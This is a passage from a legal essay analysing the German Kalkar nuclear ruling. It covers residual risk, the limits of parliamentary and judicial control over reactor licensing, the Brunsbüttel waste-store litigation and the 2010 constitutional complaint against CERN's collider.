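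This reverses the usual argument for precise statutes, which is that they let citizens predict what officials will do. Maas mainly wanted protection from a reactor, and a precise but outdated rule would have protected him less than a general one.

Smidt's lecture contains some evidence that the standard worked as the Court hoped. He said safety had improved from one licence to the next during the 1970s. The German study of reactor risks identified a relief valve that might stick open as a weak point, which led to a demand for an additional automatic valve. This was before the 1979 accident at Harrisburg in the United States, which began with such a valve. Parliament did not have to vote on the change. Smidt wasn't a neutral witness, since he worked for the nuclear research centre and thought the remaining risk acceptable, but his example is specific.

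He also acknowledged the drawbacks. In 1974 official guidelines set very cautious requirements for the containment, the outer shell that is meant to hold back radioactivity after an accident. Manufacturers could meet them only with high-strength steels. These steels proved less tough and more prone to welding faults, and manufacturers had stopped using them by 1981. Designers also had to alter large plants at a late stage because requirements kept changing, sometimes without a clear view of how one change affected the rest. Following new knowledge quickly therefore does not guarantee a safer reactor, because a requirement that looks like progress at first can later prove harmful.

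### Who decides how safe is safe enough

The main objection to the Court's reasoning is that the open standard lets others make the decision that the essentiality doctrine reserves for parliament. Maas made this objection about officials who weigh lives against electricity, and it applies equally to the experts who advise them. Engineers may be able to estimate how often a pressure vessel will fail, but their science can't determine what failure rate is acceptable.

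German lawyers saw the problem and thought there were limits on what parliament could leave to private bodies. Ernst Benda, who was the Court's president in 1981 but wasn't among the judges in the Kalkar case, explained these limits in the lecture that opens the volume by Benda and colleagues. A statute may adopt a particular edition of an engineering association's standards but, according to the prevailing view, may not adopt the association's future standards in advance, because parliament would then be handing over its power to make law. Marburger likewise thought it probably unconstitutional to transfer the decision to experts outside the state if no court could review the substance of their decision.

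The line is less clear in practice. Benda acknowledged that expert committees' rules largely determine what counts as the state of the art, and may even fix it in place. This weakens the argument from flexibility, since these rules can become outdated, as a statute can, even if they are easier to change.

The Court, like the operator, answered that fixed rules would freeze safety at an old level, but this isn't true of every numerical limit. The Court itself accepted that parliament could set rules on relatively stable matters, such as upper limits for certain kinds of radiation exposure, though it did not think parliament had to. Germany's Radiation Protection Ordinance already combined such a limit, known as the 30-millirem concept, with a duty to keep exposure as low as possible. This combination doesn't freeze safety, because the duty can become stricter while the limit stays the same.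 But the limit was set in an ordinance, not in a statute passed by parliament.

It is doubtful that parliament could have set a similar ceiling for the probability of severe accidents in 1978. Three years later, Marburger still thought the scientific basis for general risk limits wasn't secure enough. Smidt admitted that the calculations were still imprecise, though better than any before, and asked whether the legislature shouldn't now name the risk it considered acceptable. He passed on a Bavarian lawyer's comment that parliament would then be sentencing a certain number of people to death with a probability of one in 100,000. Smidt thought that avoiding the question was a little like burying one's head in the sand.

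The lawyer's joke points to a reason for the open standard other than flexibility. The standard spares members of parliament an extremely unpleasant vote, which supports the objection. If elected politicians find it too painful to name an acceptable number of deaths, that decision is hard to describe as a technical detail they can leave to a licensing office.

Benda argued that if the legislature can't specify how safe a plant must be, it must at least settle the essential points about the institutions that do, including who sits on the expert committees and how they work. He wanted a balance of scientific opinion that took minority views into account, but no seats for social groups, which would turn a committee into a rival parliament. This is a good proposal, because members of parliament need no engineering knowledge to write such rules. It goes beyond the Kalkar ruling, in which the Court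 expressly said that the legislature needn't specify the procedure for assessing risks.

### The prototype and the duty to re-examine

The Court had found that the Act was sufficient when parliament passed it, but it still had to consider whether the legislature should have acted again since then. According to the third headnote, the Basic Law may oblige the legislature to examine whether to uphold a decision if new developments that nobody could foresee at the time decisively undermine its basis.

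The Court saw no breach of this duty in 1978, mainly because the SNR-300 was a prototype. It accepted the federal government's assurance that the decision on large-scale use would not come before the 1990s. All sides agreed that the consequences feared in Münster hadn't yet occurred. The prototype also wouldn't add much to the plutonium already in circulation. Its core would hold about 900 kilograms, and about a third of the fuel elements would go for reprocessing each year. Two large conventional reactors of the type at Biblis discharged roughly the same amount of plutonium in a year.

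The comparison is reassuring about a single plant but less so about breeders in general, because the two Biblis reactors together could generate about eight times as much electricity as the SNR-300. A country that replaced conventional plants with breeders of this kind would have to handle far more plutonium for the same output, so the argument depends on the SNR-300 remaining a prototype.

The Court relied on a later political decision about commercial breeders but didn't say that this decision would need a statute. Because it had upheld section 7 for breeders as a whole, only parliament's duty to re-examine the law could have prevented the authorities from licensing a series of them without another vote.

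The Court based this duty on a broader one, which requires all organs of the state, including the legislature, to make every effort to recognise dangers early and counter them by constitutional means. It derived the broader duty from their obligation to serve the common good and protect human dignity. If signs appeared that the dangers feared in Münster were becoming probable, the legislature might have to legislate again, and it didn't have to wait until the damage was certain. But the Court set no date for a review, required no reports and left it primarily to the political organs to judge whether such signs existed.

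This follows from the fourth headnote, which bars judges from replacing the political organs' assessment of an uncertain future with their own. Hearing witnesses wouldn't have settled the matter, because the Münster court's fears concerned political developments of every kind, and judges had neither a recognised method for reaching a firm conclusion about them nor a legal standard for assessing them.

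This is hard to fault as a description of what courts can find out. A judge is no better than a politician at predicting whether a plutonium industry will lead to a police state, and voters can't remove the judge if the prediction turns out wrong. The restraint also has limits. The Court left the forecast to others, but it did examine whether the statute was definite enough and whether it fulfilled the duty to protect, since the Basic Law contains standards for both.

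But the duty to re-examine also depends on forecasts, so if judges defer to parliament on whether a danger is becoming probable, they will rarely be able to say that parliament has waited too long. The Court's other panel, the First Senate, considered this kind of case in January 1981. People living near Düsseldorf airport had complained directly to it that the legislature had failed to protect them from aircraft noise. Benda reported that the judges thought such a complaint might be justified in an extreme case, but the residents lost.

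## The duty to bear residual risk, and the case against it

The sixth headnote of the Kalkar ruling deals with the danger that remains after parliament and the authorities have done what the law requires. Maas, who lived about a kilometre from the breeder reactor, would have faced that danger even if parliament had voted specifically on breeders. The Court held that citizens must bear it. Critics attacked this holding, and at least one of its defenders doubted the reason the Court gave.

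### From the duty to protect to practical reason

The Federal Constitutional Court began by holding that a statute can violate the Basic Law if applying it puts basic rights in considerable danger, even before anyone comes to harm. The court thereby rejected the defence that the Atomic Energy Act couldn't be unconstitutional because it merely permitted a risk, and a risk infringes nobody's rights until the damage happens.

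This follows from the duty to protect. Whether and when the legislature must act, and what its rules must contain, depends on the kind of danger, how near and how large it is, the rank of the interest at stake and the rules that already exist. The Court held that a reactor disaster could have such grave consequences that even a small probability of one triggers the duty to act.

The Court then asked how anyone can know how likely a disaster is. People estimate future damage mainly from how often similar things have gone wrong before. Where they lack experience, as with a new type of reactor, they have to rely on simulations. The Court considered all such knowledge provisional, even when scientists state it as a law of nature, because a new observation may always correct it.

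Requiring the state to exclude every danger with absolute certainty would therefore misjudge the limits of human knowledge and prevent it from licensing almost any technology. Estimates based on practical reason must be enough. The Court thought the Act met this standard, because authorities may grant a licence only if the state of science and technology makes damage to life, health or property appear practically impossible. The remaining uncertainty comes from the limits of human knowledge and is inescapable, so all citizens have to bear it as a socially adequate burden.

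This is a good argument against demanding certainty, but it doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable. Engineers who can't rule out a severe accident can still aim for one in 100,000 years or one in ten million years, and the limits of knowledge don't determine which the state should require. The argument that demanding certainty would ban technology has a similar weakness. A rule that covered every machine would ban even cars and ladders, but one that covered only machines that could kill tens of thousands of people in one accident would ban very few. The Court didn't consider this narrower rule.

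### Two passages that are easy to merge

The sixth headnote doesn't contain the expression "residual risk". The Court introduced it earlier in the ruling, when it discussed definiteness and asked whether parliament had left too much to the authorities. According to the English extracts from the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, section 7 doesn't allow "residual damage" from building or running a plant, but it does allow a licence when nobody can completely rule out future damage. The Act leaves the authorities to determine which risks are tolerable, either in general regulations or plant by plant.

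The Court accepted this for much the same reason it accepted the Act's other open terms. Too many changing factors affect the risk, including the site, the strength of the materials, the methods of calculation and how people behave in a control room. The authorities must still consider all tenable scientific knowledge and must not decide arbitrarily.

The later passage on the duty to protect refers back to residual risk, but it deals with how much protection the state owes its citizens. Suppose an authority licenses a reactor although experts expect a deadly release once in 500 years. The passage on definiteness explains why parliament could let the authority assess that risk, but it doesn't make the assessment right. Under the passage on the duty to protect, the neighbours wouldn't have to accept the licence, because such a release isn't practically impossible. The Court did not hold that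 citizens must bear whatever risk an authority accepts, though a reader who merges the two passages may conclude that it did.

The mistake is understandable because lawyers soon used the same expression for both. In his lecture for Benda and colleagues, Ernst Benda treated practical reason as the Court's way of marking off residual risk.

### Danger, precaution and residual risk

German lawyers commonly divide the possible harm from a plant into three zones, which Benda also found in the Kalkar ruling.

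The first is danger, a term from police law for a situation that will probably cause damage if nobody intervenes, such as a loose roof tile above a busy pavement. Everyday experience is enough to recognise that danger, but the authorities need experts to recognise one at a reactor. The state must ensure that dangers are averted.

The next zone covers harm that is less likely or less certain but that nobody can rule out. The operator has to reduce this risk through precautions. A plausible example is the power surge that the licensing experts required the SNR-300 to withstand, although no one expected it to happen.

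Residual risk is what remains after these precautions. It includes extremely unlikely chains of events, such as a large meteorite hitting the reactor building, and the law requires no further measures against them.

The Act doesn't separate the first two zones, because its "necessary precaution" covers both. Benda saw no compelling reason to treat them differently under the constitution. He thought the boundary between precaution and residual risk mattered more, and said that where nuclear law should draw it was extremely controversial. The Federal Administrative Court had set this boundary for routine radiation at the official dose limits in 1980, but no comparable figure existed for accidents.

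Benda also complained about the terminology, because some writers distinguished "residual risk" from a "risk remainder". Marburger suggested in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* that two words would be enough. He proposed "risk" for a hazard small enough to be reasonable and therefore lawful, and "danger" for one that is excessive and therefore unlawful.

This is tidier, but if "danger" just means an unlawful hazard, an official can't find out whether a hazard is lawful by asking whether it is a danger. Marburger was aware of the problem and described a grey area in which danger might begin at a probability of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in ten million per plant and year. He wrote that calculation could not settle the choice because choosing required a value judgment.

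### How far the permitted probability must fall

Under police law, the probability needed for possible damage to count as a danger also varies. The more valuable the threatened interest and the greater the possible damage, the lower that probability. The Constitutional Court turned this rule into its limit on licences, under which the accepted probability of damage must fall as the damage becomes more serious.

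The Court gave no number or formula, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose an authority tolerates an accident that kills ten people if its probability is 1 in 10,000 a year, an average of one death in 1,000 years. Under a proportional rule, it would tolerate an accident that kills 40,000 people, about as many as Maas expected to get lung cancer, if its probability is 2.5 in 100 million a year. The average is again one death in 1,000 years.

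Other formulas also satisfy the Court's rule, with very different results:

| How the permitted probability falls | Limit for an accident with 40,000 deaths | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| By half | 1 in 20,000 a year | 2 |
| In proportion to the deaths | 1 in 40 million a year | 0.001 |
| With the square of the deaths | 1 in 160 billion a year | 0.00000025 |

The rule therefore requires the probability to fall as the harm grows, but doesn't specify by how much. Halving the probability seems far too lenient when the number of deaths is 4,000 times higher. Dividing it by the square of 4,000 might appeal to someone who thinks that one disaster with 40,000 deaths is much worse than 4,000 accidents with ten deaths each, because it could destroy a region as well as kill its inhabitants. But the resulting limit of one disaster in 160 billion years covers more than ten times the age of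 the universe. No test could confirm such a figure, and the engineers are much more likely to have overlooked something. Even the proportional limit of 1 in 40 million is hard to verify for a new type of plant.

A risk limit for each plant also doesn't limit the country's total risk. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe accident each year, the probability of at least one such accident among 20 reactors over 40 years is about 0.8 per cent. With the 120 breeders that Maas predicted, it would be about 4.7 per cent. Both calculations assume that the probability stays constant and that one accident doesn't make another more likely. If the limit were 1 in ten million, the probability for the 20 reactors would be only about 0.008 per cent, so the choice of limit within Marburger's grey area can change the total risk about a hundredfold.

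Lawrence's study of residual risk, *Grundrechtsschutz, technischer Wandel und Generationenverantwortung* (1989), takes up the criticism that nobody controlled the growth of nuclear power. Authorities and courts examined each plant on its own, so every plant could meet the legal standard while the total risk kept rising. Nuclear power's share of West German electricity rose from about 9 per cent in 1975 to 36 per cent at the end of 1985, when 19 plants were running.

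Electricity from a reactor replaces electricity from another source, which has its own risks, as defenders of the Court can point out. But someone has to compare those risks, and the office that licenses a single plant doesn't look at the whole country. Marburger accepted that the state had to reduce the total risk from technology. He thought parliament should set numerical risk limits by statute if the science ever became reliable enough, and that the limits would need regular review. This would be a sensible way to control the total risk, provided the limits took account of the number of plants.

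### Limits of knowledge or limits of money

The phrase "practical reason" came from the legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer. He thought the operator had to avert dangers whatever the cost, but for risks below the threshold of danger, the authorities could consider whether a precaution was technically feasible and economically reasonable. The Court adopted his phrase but attributed the remaining uncertainty solely to the limits of human knowledge.

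Marburger, who defended the idea of a permitted risk, didn't believe this explanation. If knowledge were the only limit, he argued, the duty to take precautions would be practically endless, because almost any safety standard can be improved if money doesn't matter. For example, engineers may know how to build another cooling system that would cut the yearly probability of a meltdown from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. If the operator doesn't build it because it costs 500 million marks, the risk it would have removed remains because of the price.

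Marburger therefore read proportionality into practical reason. On his reading, cost is irrelevant when a danger is clear, and safety has priority in cases of doubt. But in the grey area, the operator may stop adding protection once an accident is unlikely enough and further measures would cost far more than they are worth. He thought it dishonest to keep quiet about this trade-off. He also thought the assessment must include the risk of doing without a technology, because safety rules that closed indispensable power stations could endanger the lives they are meant to protect.

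This last argument works better for power stations in general, which Germany could hardly do without, than for the SNR-300. The country could do without a single 300-megawatt prototype whose main benefit was to prepare a decision the government didn't expect before the 1990s.

Benda found no clear guidance on cost in the Kalkar ruling. He thought that taking cost into account when drawing the boundary of residual risk was at least constitutionally defensible, because the operator has basic rights too. But he didn't want the question of whether a precaution was scientifically necessary to be decided by cost. He also pointed out that practical reason isn't a reliable way to draw the boundary, since applying it involves a value judgment.

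Marburger's account is more convincing than the Court's because it explains why real plants lack some safeguards that engineers could devise. It also makes the duty to bear the remaining risk harder to justify. If cost helps to set the limit, part of that risk isn't inescapable but remains because somebody decided that removing it would be too expensive. Such a decision can be reasonable, since the same money might save more lives in hospitals or on the roads. But it also puts a value on human life, and Maas wanted parliament to make decisions of that kind.

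### Whether a licensed risk is an encroachment

German constitutional law distinguishes between failing to protect a right and encroaching on it. When the state encroaches on a right, for example by locking someone up, it needs a statutory basis and must show that the measure is proportionate. The legislature has more freedom in choosing how to protect people from third parties.

Critics want to treat a licensed risk to life as an encroachment. A company may not run a reactor without a permit, so the neighbours face the risk only because officials have allowed it. Lawrence examines, among other views, the view that the state is directly responsible for nuclear risks because it licenses the plants. The Constitutional Court's First Senate later moved some way towards this position. Benda reports that in its decision on the Mülheim-Kärlich nuclear plant, the Senate referred to the state's own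 share of responsibility for the possible dangers.

The classification could have made a difference to Maas. A measure is proportionate only if no milder one would achieve the same purpose equally well, so the Court would have had to consider his argument that Germany could meet its demand for electricity more safely.

In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court held that section 7 itself didn't encroach on the neighbours' rights, and that at most an authority's decision on a particular plant could. The section rules out a licence if running the plant would lead to damage that infringes basic rights. In support, the Court pointed out that a statute that restricts a basic right generally has to name it. Section 12 of the Act names the right to bodily integrity because it restricts that right, and section 7 would have had to do the same if it had permitted actual harm.

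This depends on keeping a risk of damage separate from damage. The distinction makes sense for a single reactor and an extremely unlikely accident, because by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. It makes less sense when many small risks add up. Maas claimed that a large reprocessing plant would cause several hundred additional cases of cancer in every year of operation. The Court didn't test his estimate, and the Kalkar permit didn't cover such a plant. But if he was right, the harm would have been practically certain, even though no doctor could have told which cancers the plant had caused. Calling this a mere risk would hide the fact that the state expected people to fall ill.

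Marburger wrote, more candidly than the Court, that any safety standard short of perfection accepts that, statistically, many people are certain to die in accidents. He still rejected a right to freedom from risk, because no industrial society could grant one. Benda similarly held that citizens living near a nuclear plant can't demand a life without risk, but can demand that the state minimise the risk.

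The critics are right that the state shares responsibility for what it licenses. But treating the risk as an encroachment wouldn't necessarily have helped the neighbours. A proportionality test lets the state count benefits in the operator's favour, and Marburger used the same principle to justify forgoing further safety measures once they became too expensive. The Court's requirement that damage be practically impossible, as written, doesn't allow this trade-off. Under a proportionality test, Maas might have got the alternatives to breeders considered, but with a weaker safety standard.

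### Who accepted the burden

The Court called the remaining uncertainty a "socially adequate" burden, which suggests that society regards it as a normal part of life, like the chance of an accident on the way to work. Lawrence objects that the label is the result of a value judgment already made, and doesn't explain where the burden belongs among the rights in the Basic Law and the limits it places on them.

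This objection is right about the wording. The dispute was over whether people should accept the danger of a reactor accident, and calling that danger socially adequate assumes that they should. The Court also could not simply point to general agreement. By 1986 the Social Democrats, West Germany's second-largest party, had distanced themselves from nuclear energy.

Marburger offered a better foundation for the duty than the label. Because the Basic Law gives the federation power to legislate on railways, aviation, road traffic and nuclear energy, he concluded that it is open to technology and must accept the unavoidable risks that come with it. Fritz Ossenbühl, whose opinion the operator had used in the Kalkar case, took a similar view of lawsuits. In a sentence that Lawrence quotes, he called it inadmissible to sue on the ground that nuclear energy is dangerous as such.

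These replies rebut the argument that judges should ban nuclear power altogether, but they don't determine how safe a plant has to be. The clause that allows the federation to make laws on nuclear energy doesn't specify how much risk people must accept, just as a clause on aviation wouldn't specify how many crashes they must accept.

The more promising defence, that parliament consented on citizens' behalf when it passed the Atomic Energy Act, falls short because parliament approved a technology and an open-ended safety standard without agreeing to a level of risk. As it stands, the court's term "socially adequate" describes a burden that the law imposes whether or not the people who bear it agree.

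Marburger thought the public was more likely to accept such risks if lawyers spoke about them openly. Many safety rules instead implied that accidents could not happen if everyone complied. The law required the Federal Railway to run its trains safely, for example, and high-pressure gas pipes to remain leak-tight. Marburger's advice was sound, and the Court could have followed it by saying plainly that the Act allows some people to die so that others can have electricity.

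### Neighbours and later generations

The burden doesn't fall equally on "all citizens". If the SNR-300 had released plutonium, a farmer a kilometre away would have been in much greater danger than a shopkeeper in Munich, although both could have used its electricity. The authorities knew that distance mattered, since their safety advisers had ruled out a site with too many people nearby.

Marburger noted that people face different total risks from technology, depending on the machines they use at work, the traffic they join and the factories near their home. He answered that people in an industrial society have to live with such risks. This view can be developed into an argument from reciprocity, in which the farmer bears the risk of the reactor, somebody else lives beside a refinery or under a flight path, and everyone benefits from these technologies together.

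In an industrial country, such burdens may roughly balance out across the population, but not necessarily for each person. The farmer near the reactor may have a refinery nearby as well. The headnote is best read as saying that nobody can claim a personal exemption from the residual risk, not that everybody carries the same share. On that reading, the people nearest the plant have a good claim to extra protection. The official limit on population near the site reduced the number of people at greatest risk but did not protect those who stayed.

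Nuclear law entitles people harmed by an accident to compensation. The operator is liable even if nobody was at fault, and section 7 requires it to have the means to pay. Marburger didn't think liability could replace prevention, because liability can only treat life and health as sums of money. A company may also find it cheaper to pay compensation than to prevent the damage. So compensation makes the uneven burden less unfair but can't justify a lower standard of safety.

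People not yet born raise a harder problem because they can't vote for a different policy. Benda reports the legal scholar Hasso Hofmann's argument that, when storing nuclear waste long-term, the state must not expose later generations to greater dangers than the Basic Law lets it impose on people alive now and their immediate successors. Benda thought the residual risk to future generations deserved at least some weight.

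Hofmann's rule is attractive because it requires equal treatment rather than perfect safety, but it is hard to apply to plutonium, which remains dangerous for tens of thousands of years. Nobody knows whether people that far in the future will remember where the waste is or be able to deal with it more easily than people can today. The Court's reply that citizens must bear risks nobody can know is least satisfactory here, because one generation would get the electricity while later ones would bear much of the uncertainty.

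### Known accidents and unknown ones

In 1977, the Freiburg court demanded burst protection at Wyhl against a known but very unlikely accident, the failure of the pressure vessel. Lawrence lists the decision as a demand for "absolute safety".

That label fits if the judges would have required the protection however unlikely a burst was. The Constitutional Court rejected such a standard with good reason, because any protective structure can also fail. A court that insisted on certainty would have to demand a second structure in case the first failed, and then a third.

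But one can also defend the Freiburg demand without asking for certainty. A burst vessel could release so much radioactivity that, under the sliding scale, the probability of a burst would have to be extremely low. If the experts couldn't show that it was, a court could reasonably require another safeguard against this one identified accident. The plant could still get a licence despite its other risks. The Constitutional Court cited the Freiburg decision when it explained how strict the "state of science and technology" standard is. The operator's best answer would have been evidence that the vessel was practically certain to hold.

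Lawrence describes residual risks as extremely unlikely or unknown, and critics can fairly object to grouping the two. Experts who call a burst vessel unlikely have at least examined the steel, the welds and the pressure. But they have no estimate of the probability of an accident they have never imagined. That probability may be quite high, and the accident counts as a residual risk only because they don't know about it.

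The Court's reasoning also mixes known and unknown risks. The Court requires damage to appear practically impossible given current knowledge, which is a sensible test for accidents that experts have studied. But it also requires citizens to bear risks beyond human knowledge, including hazards that might turn out to be both large and avoidable.

Defenders can point to the moving standard in section 7 and to the authorities' freedom to refuse a licence. Section 17 also lets them impose conditions on a licence or withdraw it. Marburger added a general principle, derived from the duty to protect, that the state must not allow a new technology until people can control its risks sufficiently.

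These safeguards work well when a hazard gives some warning, such as a valve that sticks during a test or a crack that inspectors find early, because the warning can lead to a new requirement before anyone gets hurt. They are much less useful when the first sign of the hazard is a disaster. For a technology that could cause such a disaster, Marburger's principle offers better protection than the headnote, because the people who want to use the technology must first show that they can control it. He didn't explain how much control is enough, and the Court left such judgments largely to the licensing authorities.

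## Who decides how much risk remains: agencies or courts

The Kalkar ruling left it to the licensing authorities to determine which risks are tolerable, but it didn't settle how closely courts may review their decisions. This matters to people living near a reactor almost as much as the safety standard itself, because a rule that damage must be practically impossible gives them little protection if the authority that grants the licence also makes the final decision on whether the plant meets it.

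### Mülheim-Kärlich and Wyhl

In 1979 the Constitutional Court's First Senate decided a case about the Mülheim-Kärlich nuclear plant on the Rhine. A neighbour had sued over the permit, and an appeal court had refused to stop the project while the suit was pending. The Senate rejected the neighbour's complaint about that refusal, but its reasoning helped later plaintiffs. It said that the state shares responsibility for what it licenses and that the licensing procedure is itself a form of protection. An authority that ignores the rules on hearing objections may therefore infringe the neighbours' right to life and health as well as a rule of procedure.

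This is a sensible response to a statute that doesn't specify how safe a reactor must be. If officials have to fill the gap, the people at risk should at least be able to tell them what they have overlooked. But the authority can hear the neighbours' objections and still reject them, and a court eventually has to decide what happens then.

Opponents of the planned reactor at Wyhl occupied the building site for nine months in 1975, as Winter (2012) records in *Aufstieg und Fall der Kernenergie in Deutschland*, and two years later the judges in Freiburg demanded protection against a burst pressure vessel. But in its judgment of 19 December 1985 on the first partial licence, the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the neighbours. It held that a court may not replace the executive's evaluation of a scientific dispute, or the risk assessment that follows from it, with its own. Lawyers have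 relied on this rule ever since. A brief against the Biblis reactor, which the physicians' organisation IPPNW published, quotes both the rule and the passage in the Kalkar ruling that it comes from.

Judges still check whether the authority worked from adequate data and took account of the state of science and technology at the time of its decision. Suppose one expert expects a pressure vessel to burst once in a million years and another expects it once in 50,000. A judge in Freiburg in 1977 might have sided with the more cautious expert. After the Wyhl judgment, the judge could only ask whether the authority had obtained both opinions and had a tenable reason for preferring one. The judge could annul the licence if the authority had never looked at the second opinion, but would have to accept a tenable choice between the two, even if he would have decided differently.

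This goes further than the Kalkar ruling, which left it to the courts to settle disputes about the Act's open terms. The administrative judges concluded from that ruling that courts, like parliament, had to hold back. Their conclusion is defensible, because a judge has no better claim than an official to know how many deaths are acceptable. But it means that neither parliament nor the courts decide how much risk is acceptable, which makes Maas's complaint about officials weighing lives against electricity more serious than it was in 1978.

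The Wyhl judgment also made the standard stricter by holding that the necessary precaution covers a mere suspicion of danger, or even a "potential for concern". For example, if doctors find slightly more leukaemia near plants of a certain type, officials have to consider precautions straight away, even if the doctors don't know whether radiation is the cause. Neighbours thus got a demanding standard but only a limited right to have a court enforce it.

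### An attack on the Brunsbüttel waste store

A dispute about nuclear waste made the limits of this arrangement clearer. A 2002 law required operators of nuclear power stations to store their spent fuel on site until they could deliver it to a final repository. On 28 November 2003 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed such a store at Brunsbüttel, in the northern state of Schleswig-Holstein. The operator could keep up to 80 sealed metal casks there for 40 years, in a concrete building with walls 1.2 metres thick.

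A man who lived about six kilometres away sued because he feared that terrorists might crash an airliner into the building or fire armour-piercing weapons at the casks. In January 2007 the state's higher administrative court dismissed his claim without examining how likely either attack was. It held that terrorists aim at the state and the public in general, so the rule requiring protection against them exists for the public, protects people living nearby only as a side effect, and gives no individual a right to sue.

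On 10 April 2008 the Federal Administrative Court overturned this decision (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2008). It found the people at risk easy to identify, since they are those whom the escaping radiation could reach, whatever the attackers' motives. It also reasoned that one person's risk is no smaller because many others share it. The judges relied as well on the dynamic protection of basic rights. Parliament had described interference by third parties in very broad terms, in their view so that the Act would cover new kinds of threat.

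The operator also argued that both attacks were part of the residual risk, which neighbours can't require anyone to reduce. Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand a defined set of accidents, called design-basis accidents, and there was a precedent from 1997 in which the Federal Administrative Court treated whatever lay beyond that set as residual risk. On this view, a neighbour has no claim to protection from an accident that the official list leaves out.

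The judges of 2008 refused to apply that precedent to every event beyond the list. They thought it absurd to require precautions against a mere potential for concern while leaving clearly recognised accidents to the authority's discretion. They also pointed out that safety practice had changed, and that authorities now worked with four levels of safety, the fourth of which covered rare events beyond the design basis, including aircraft crashes. If the state of science and technology requires a measure, the authority can't treat it as an optional reduction of residual risk, because residual risk is by definition what nobody can reduce further.

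This correction is valuable because it stops an authority from turning a known and avoidable hazard into a burden for citizens just by leaving it off a list. But the definition is too simple, because cost also limits precautions, as Marburger had argued, and somebody has to decide when to stop adding them. The judges left that decision to the licensing authority. They expressly listed the amount of residual risk that people must accept among the matters that courts can review only to a limited extent.

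The neighbour had won the right to be heard, but the federal judges sent the case back to Schleswig with instructions. He could not demand any particular safeguard. He had to describe a course of events that revealed a gap in the protection, was too likely to count as residual risk and could cause harm beyond the legal limit. The Schleswig court then had to check whether the authority could reasonably conclude that the operator's and the state's measures together made such harm practically impossible. The interior ministry's assessment of a deliberate airliner crash unexpectedly helped the neighbour. According to the federal judges, the ministry considered such a crash improbable but couldn't rule it out, and such a crash could not be counted as residual risk.

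### How the store lost its licence

In the second round, the neighbour attacked the evidence, according to the judgment of the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013), the higher administrative court in Schleswig. He said the authority had relied on 1992 firing tests with a type of weapon that was now outdated. From the heavily shortened report he had received, he thought the authority's experts had assumed a single attacker or a very small group and at most two hits. He wanted them to assume at least ten trained attackers with modern weapons that could fire in quick succession. He also claimed that the authority had never examined the crash of a fully fuelled airliner of the largest type about to enter service. And he cited an environmental activist's confession to firing armour-piercing rockets at a reactor under construction near Lyon in 1982.

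These were his claims, and some rested on studies he had submitted himself. But they were the right kind of claim, because they concerned what the authority had investigated rather than how much risk it should accept. On 19 June 2013 the Schleswig court annulled the licence and refused leave to appeal. The Federal Administrative Court's order of 8 January 2015 made the annulment final, and the licence ceased to have effect.

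The Schleswig judges found that the federal office hadn't sufficiently investigated and assessed the risks of a deliberate crash and of armour-piercing weapons. The courts did not find the store unsafe, as the state government stressed in an answer printed by the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, the state parliament. According to the same answer, the federal judges in 2015 found nothing wrong with the Schleswig court's legal view on the weapons.

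The neighbour's victory forced the authorities to examine the attacks again, but no judge could tell them how thick to build the walls. On 16 January 2015 the state's environment ministry ordered the operator to arrange licensed storage without delay. The operator applied for a new licence on 16 November 2015, and in February 2020 it also applied for permission to store fuel there for up to five years. BASE's *Standort-Zwischenlager Brunsbüttel Zusammenfassende Darstellung und Bewertung* (2025) shows that the regulator that had since taken over these licences was still working on the 2015 application ten years later. The spent fuel still had to be stored somewhere, which is the sort of lasting commitment that the Münster judges had feared in 1977.

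Most plaintiffs didn't get even that far. In January 2006 the administrative court in Munich dismissed suits over a similar storage facility in Bavaria. The Federal Administrative Court refused appeals that August, and the Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaints in August 2008, according to a later Bavarian judgment published by Gesetze Bayern. The plaintiff at Brunsbüttel said the Munich judges had agreed that an attack with portable armour-piercing weapons wasn't automatically a residual risk. But when a danger isn't classed as a residual risk, plaintiffs can only get a review of how the authority dealt with it, and the authority often passes.

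Judicial review became somewhat stricter over time. In a case about the store at the Unterweser power station, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2012) held that an authority must consider developments it can foresee when it grants the licence, if there are enough data for at least a rough assessment. An authority that licenses a building for 40 years therefore can't simply assume that attackers will always use today's weapons.

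### The complaint against CERN

In all these cases, everyone agreed that the material was deadly and argued about whether the safeguards were good enough. The Constitutional Court faced a different kind of claim in 2010. CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research near Geneva, had built a particle accelerator called the Large Hadron Collider in a ring-shaped tunnel 27 kilometres long. It was designed to smash protons together at up to 14 trillion electronvolts, more energy than any earlier collider had reached. According to some theories of gravity, such collisions could create tiny black holes. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres away, feared that one of these might grow and swallow the Earth, in the worst case in less than five years.

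Germany was one of CERN's 20 member states and had a vote on its council. The woman therefore asked the German courts to order the federal government to press CERN to limit the collider's energy to the level older accelerators had already reached safely. The administrative court in Cologne and the higher court in Münster, which had once referred the Kalkar case, both refused. On 18 February 2010 a chamber of the Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), declined to hear her complaint.

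Its statement of the law was stricter than anything in the Kalkar ruling. An event on an apocalyptic scale must be practically impossible, judged by the state of science and technology. If such an event is an intelligible possibility that scientists discuss or can't completely exclude, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state helps create the risk, it must stop. Purely hypothetical chains of cause and effect that raise no reasonable doubt of this kind belong to the residual risk that all citizens must bear.

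The woman failed because she hadn't shown that there was any danger. The judges required a coherent account of how the harm might come about, one that engaged with the opposing arguments at an adequate technical level and didn't rely on assumptions that contradict the established knowledge of the field. She had used ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. She had also argued that the state must act until someone disproved her warning by experiment. The judges replied that a complainant can't meet her own burden by telling the state to refute her, because then anyone could stop any research project by inventing a disaster it might cause.

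The judges also held that the scale of possible harm obliges the state to act only when there is a substantiated warning. They distinguished the case from Kalkar and Mülheim-Kärlich, where nobody had disputed that a reactor contains lethal radioactivity. The Kalkar ruling's sliding scale, under which a graver harm needs a smaller probability, therefore applies only once a complainant has shown that the harm is a real possibility. Anyone who asked a German court to act on warnings about advanced AI would have to pass the same test.

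### Speculation or deference

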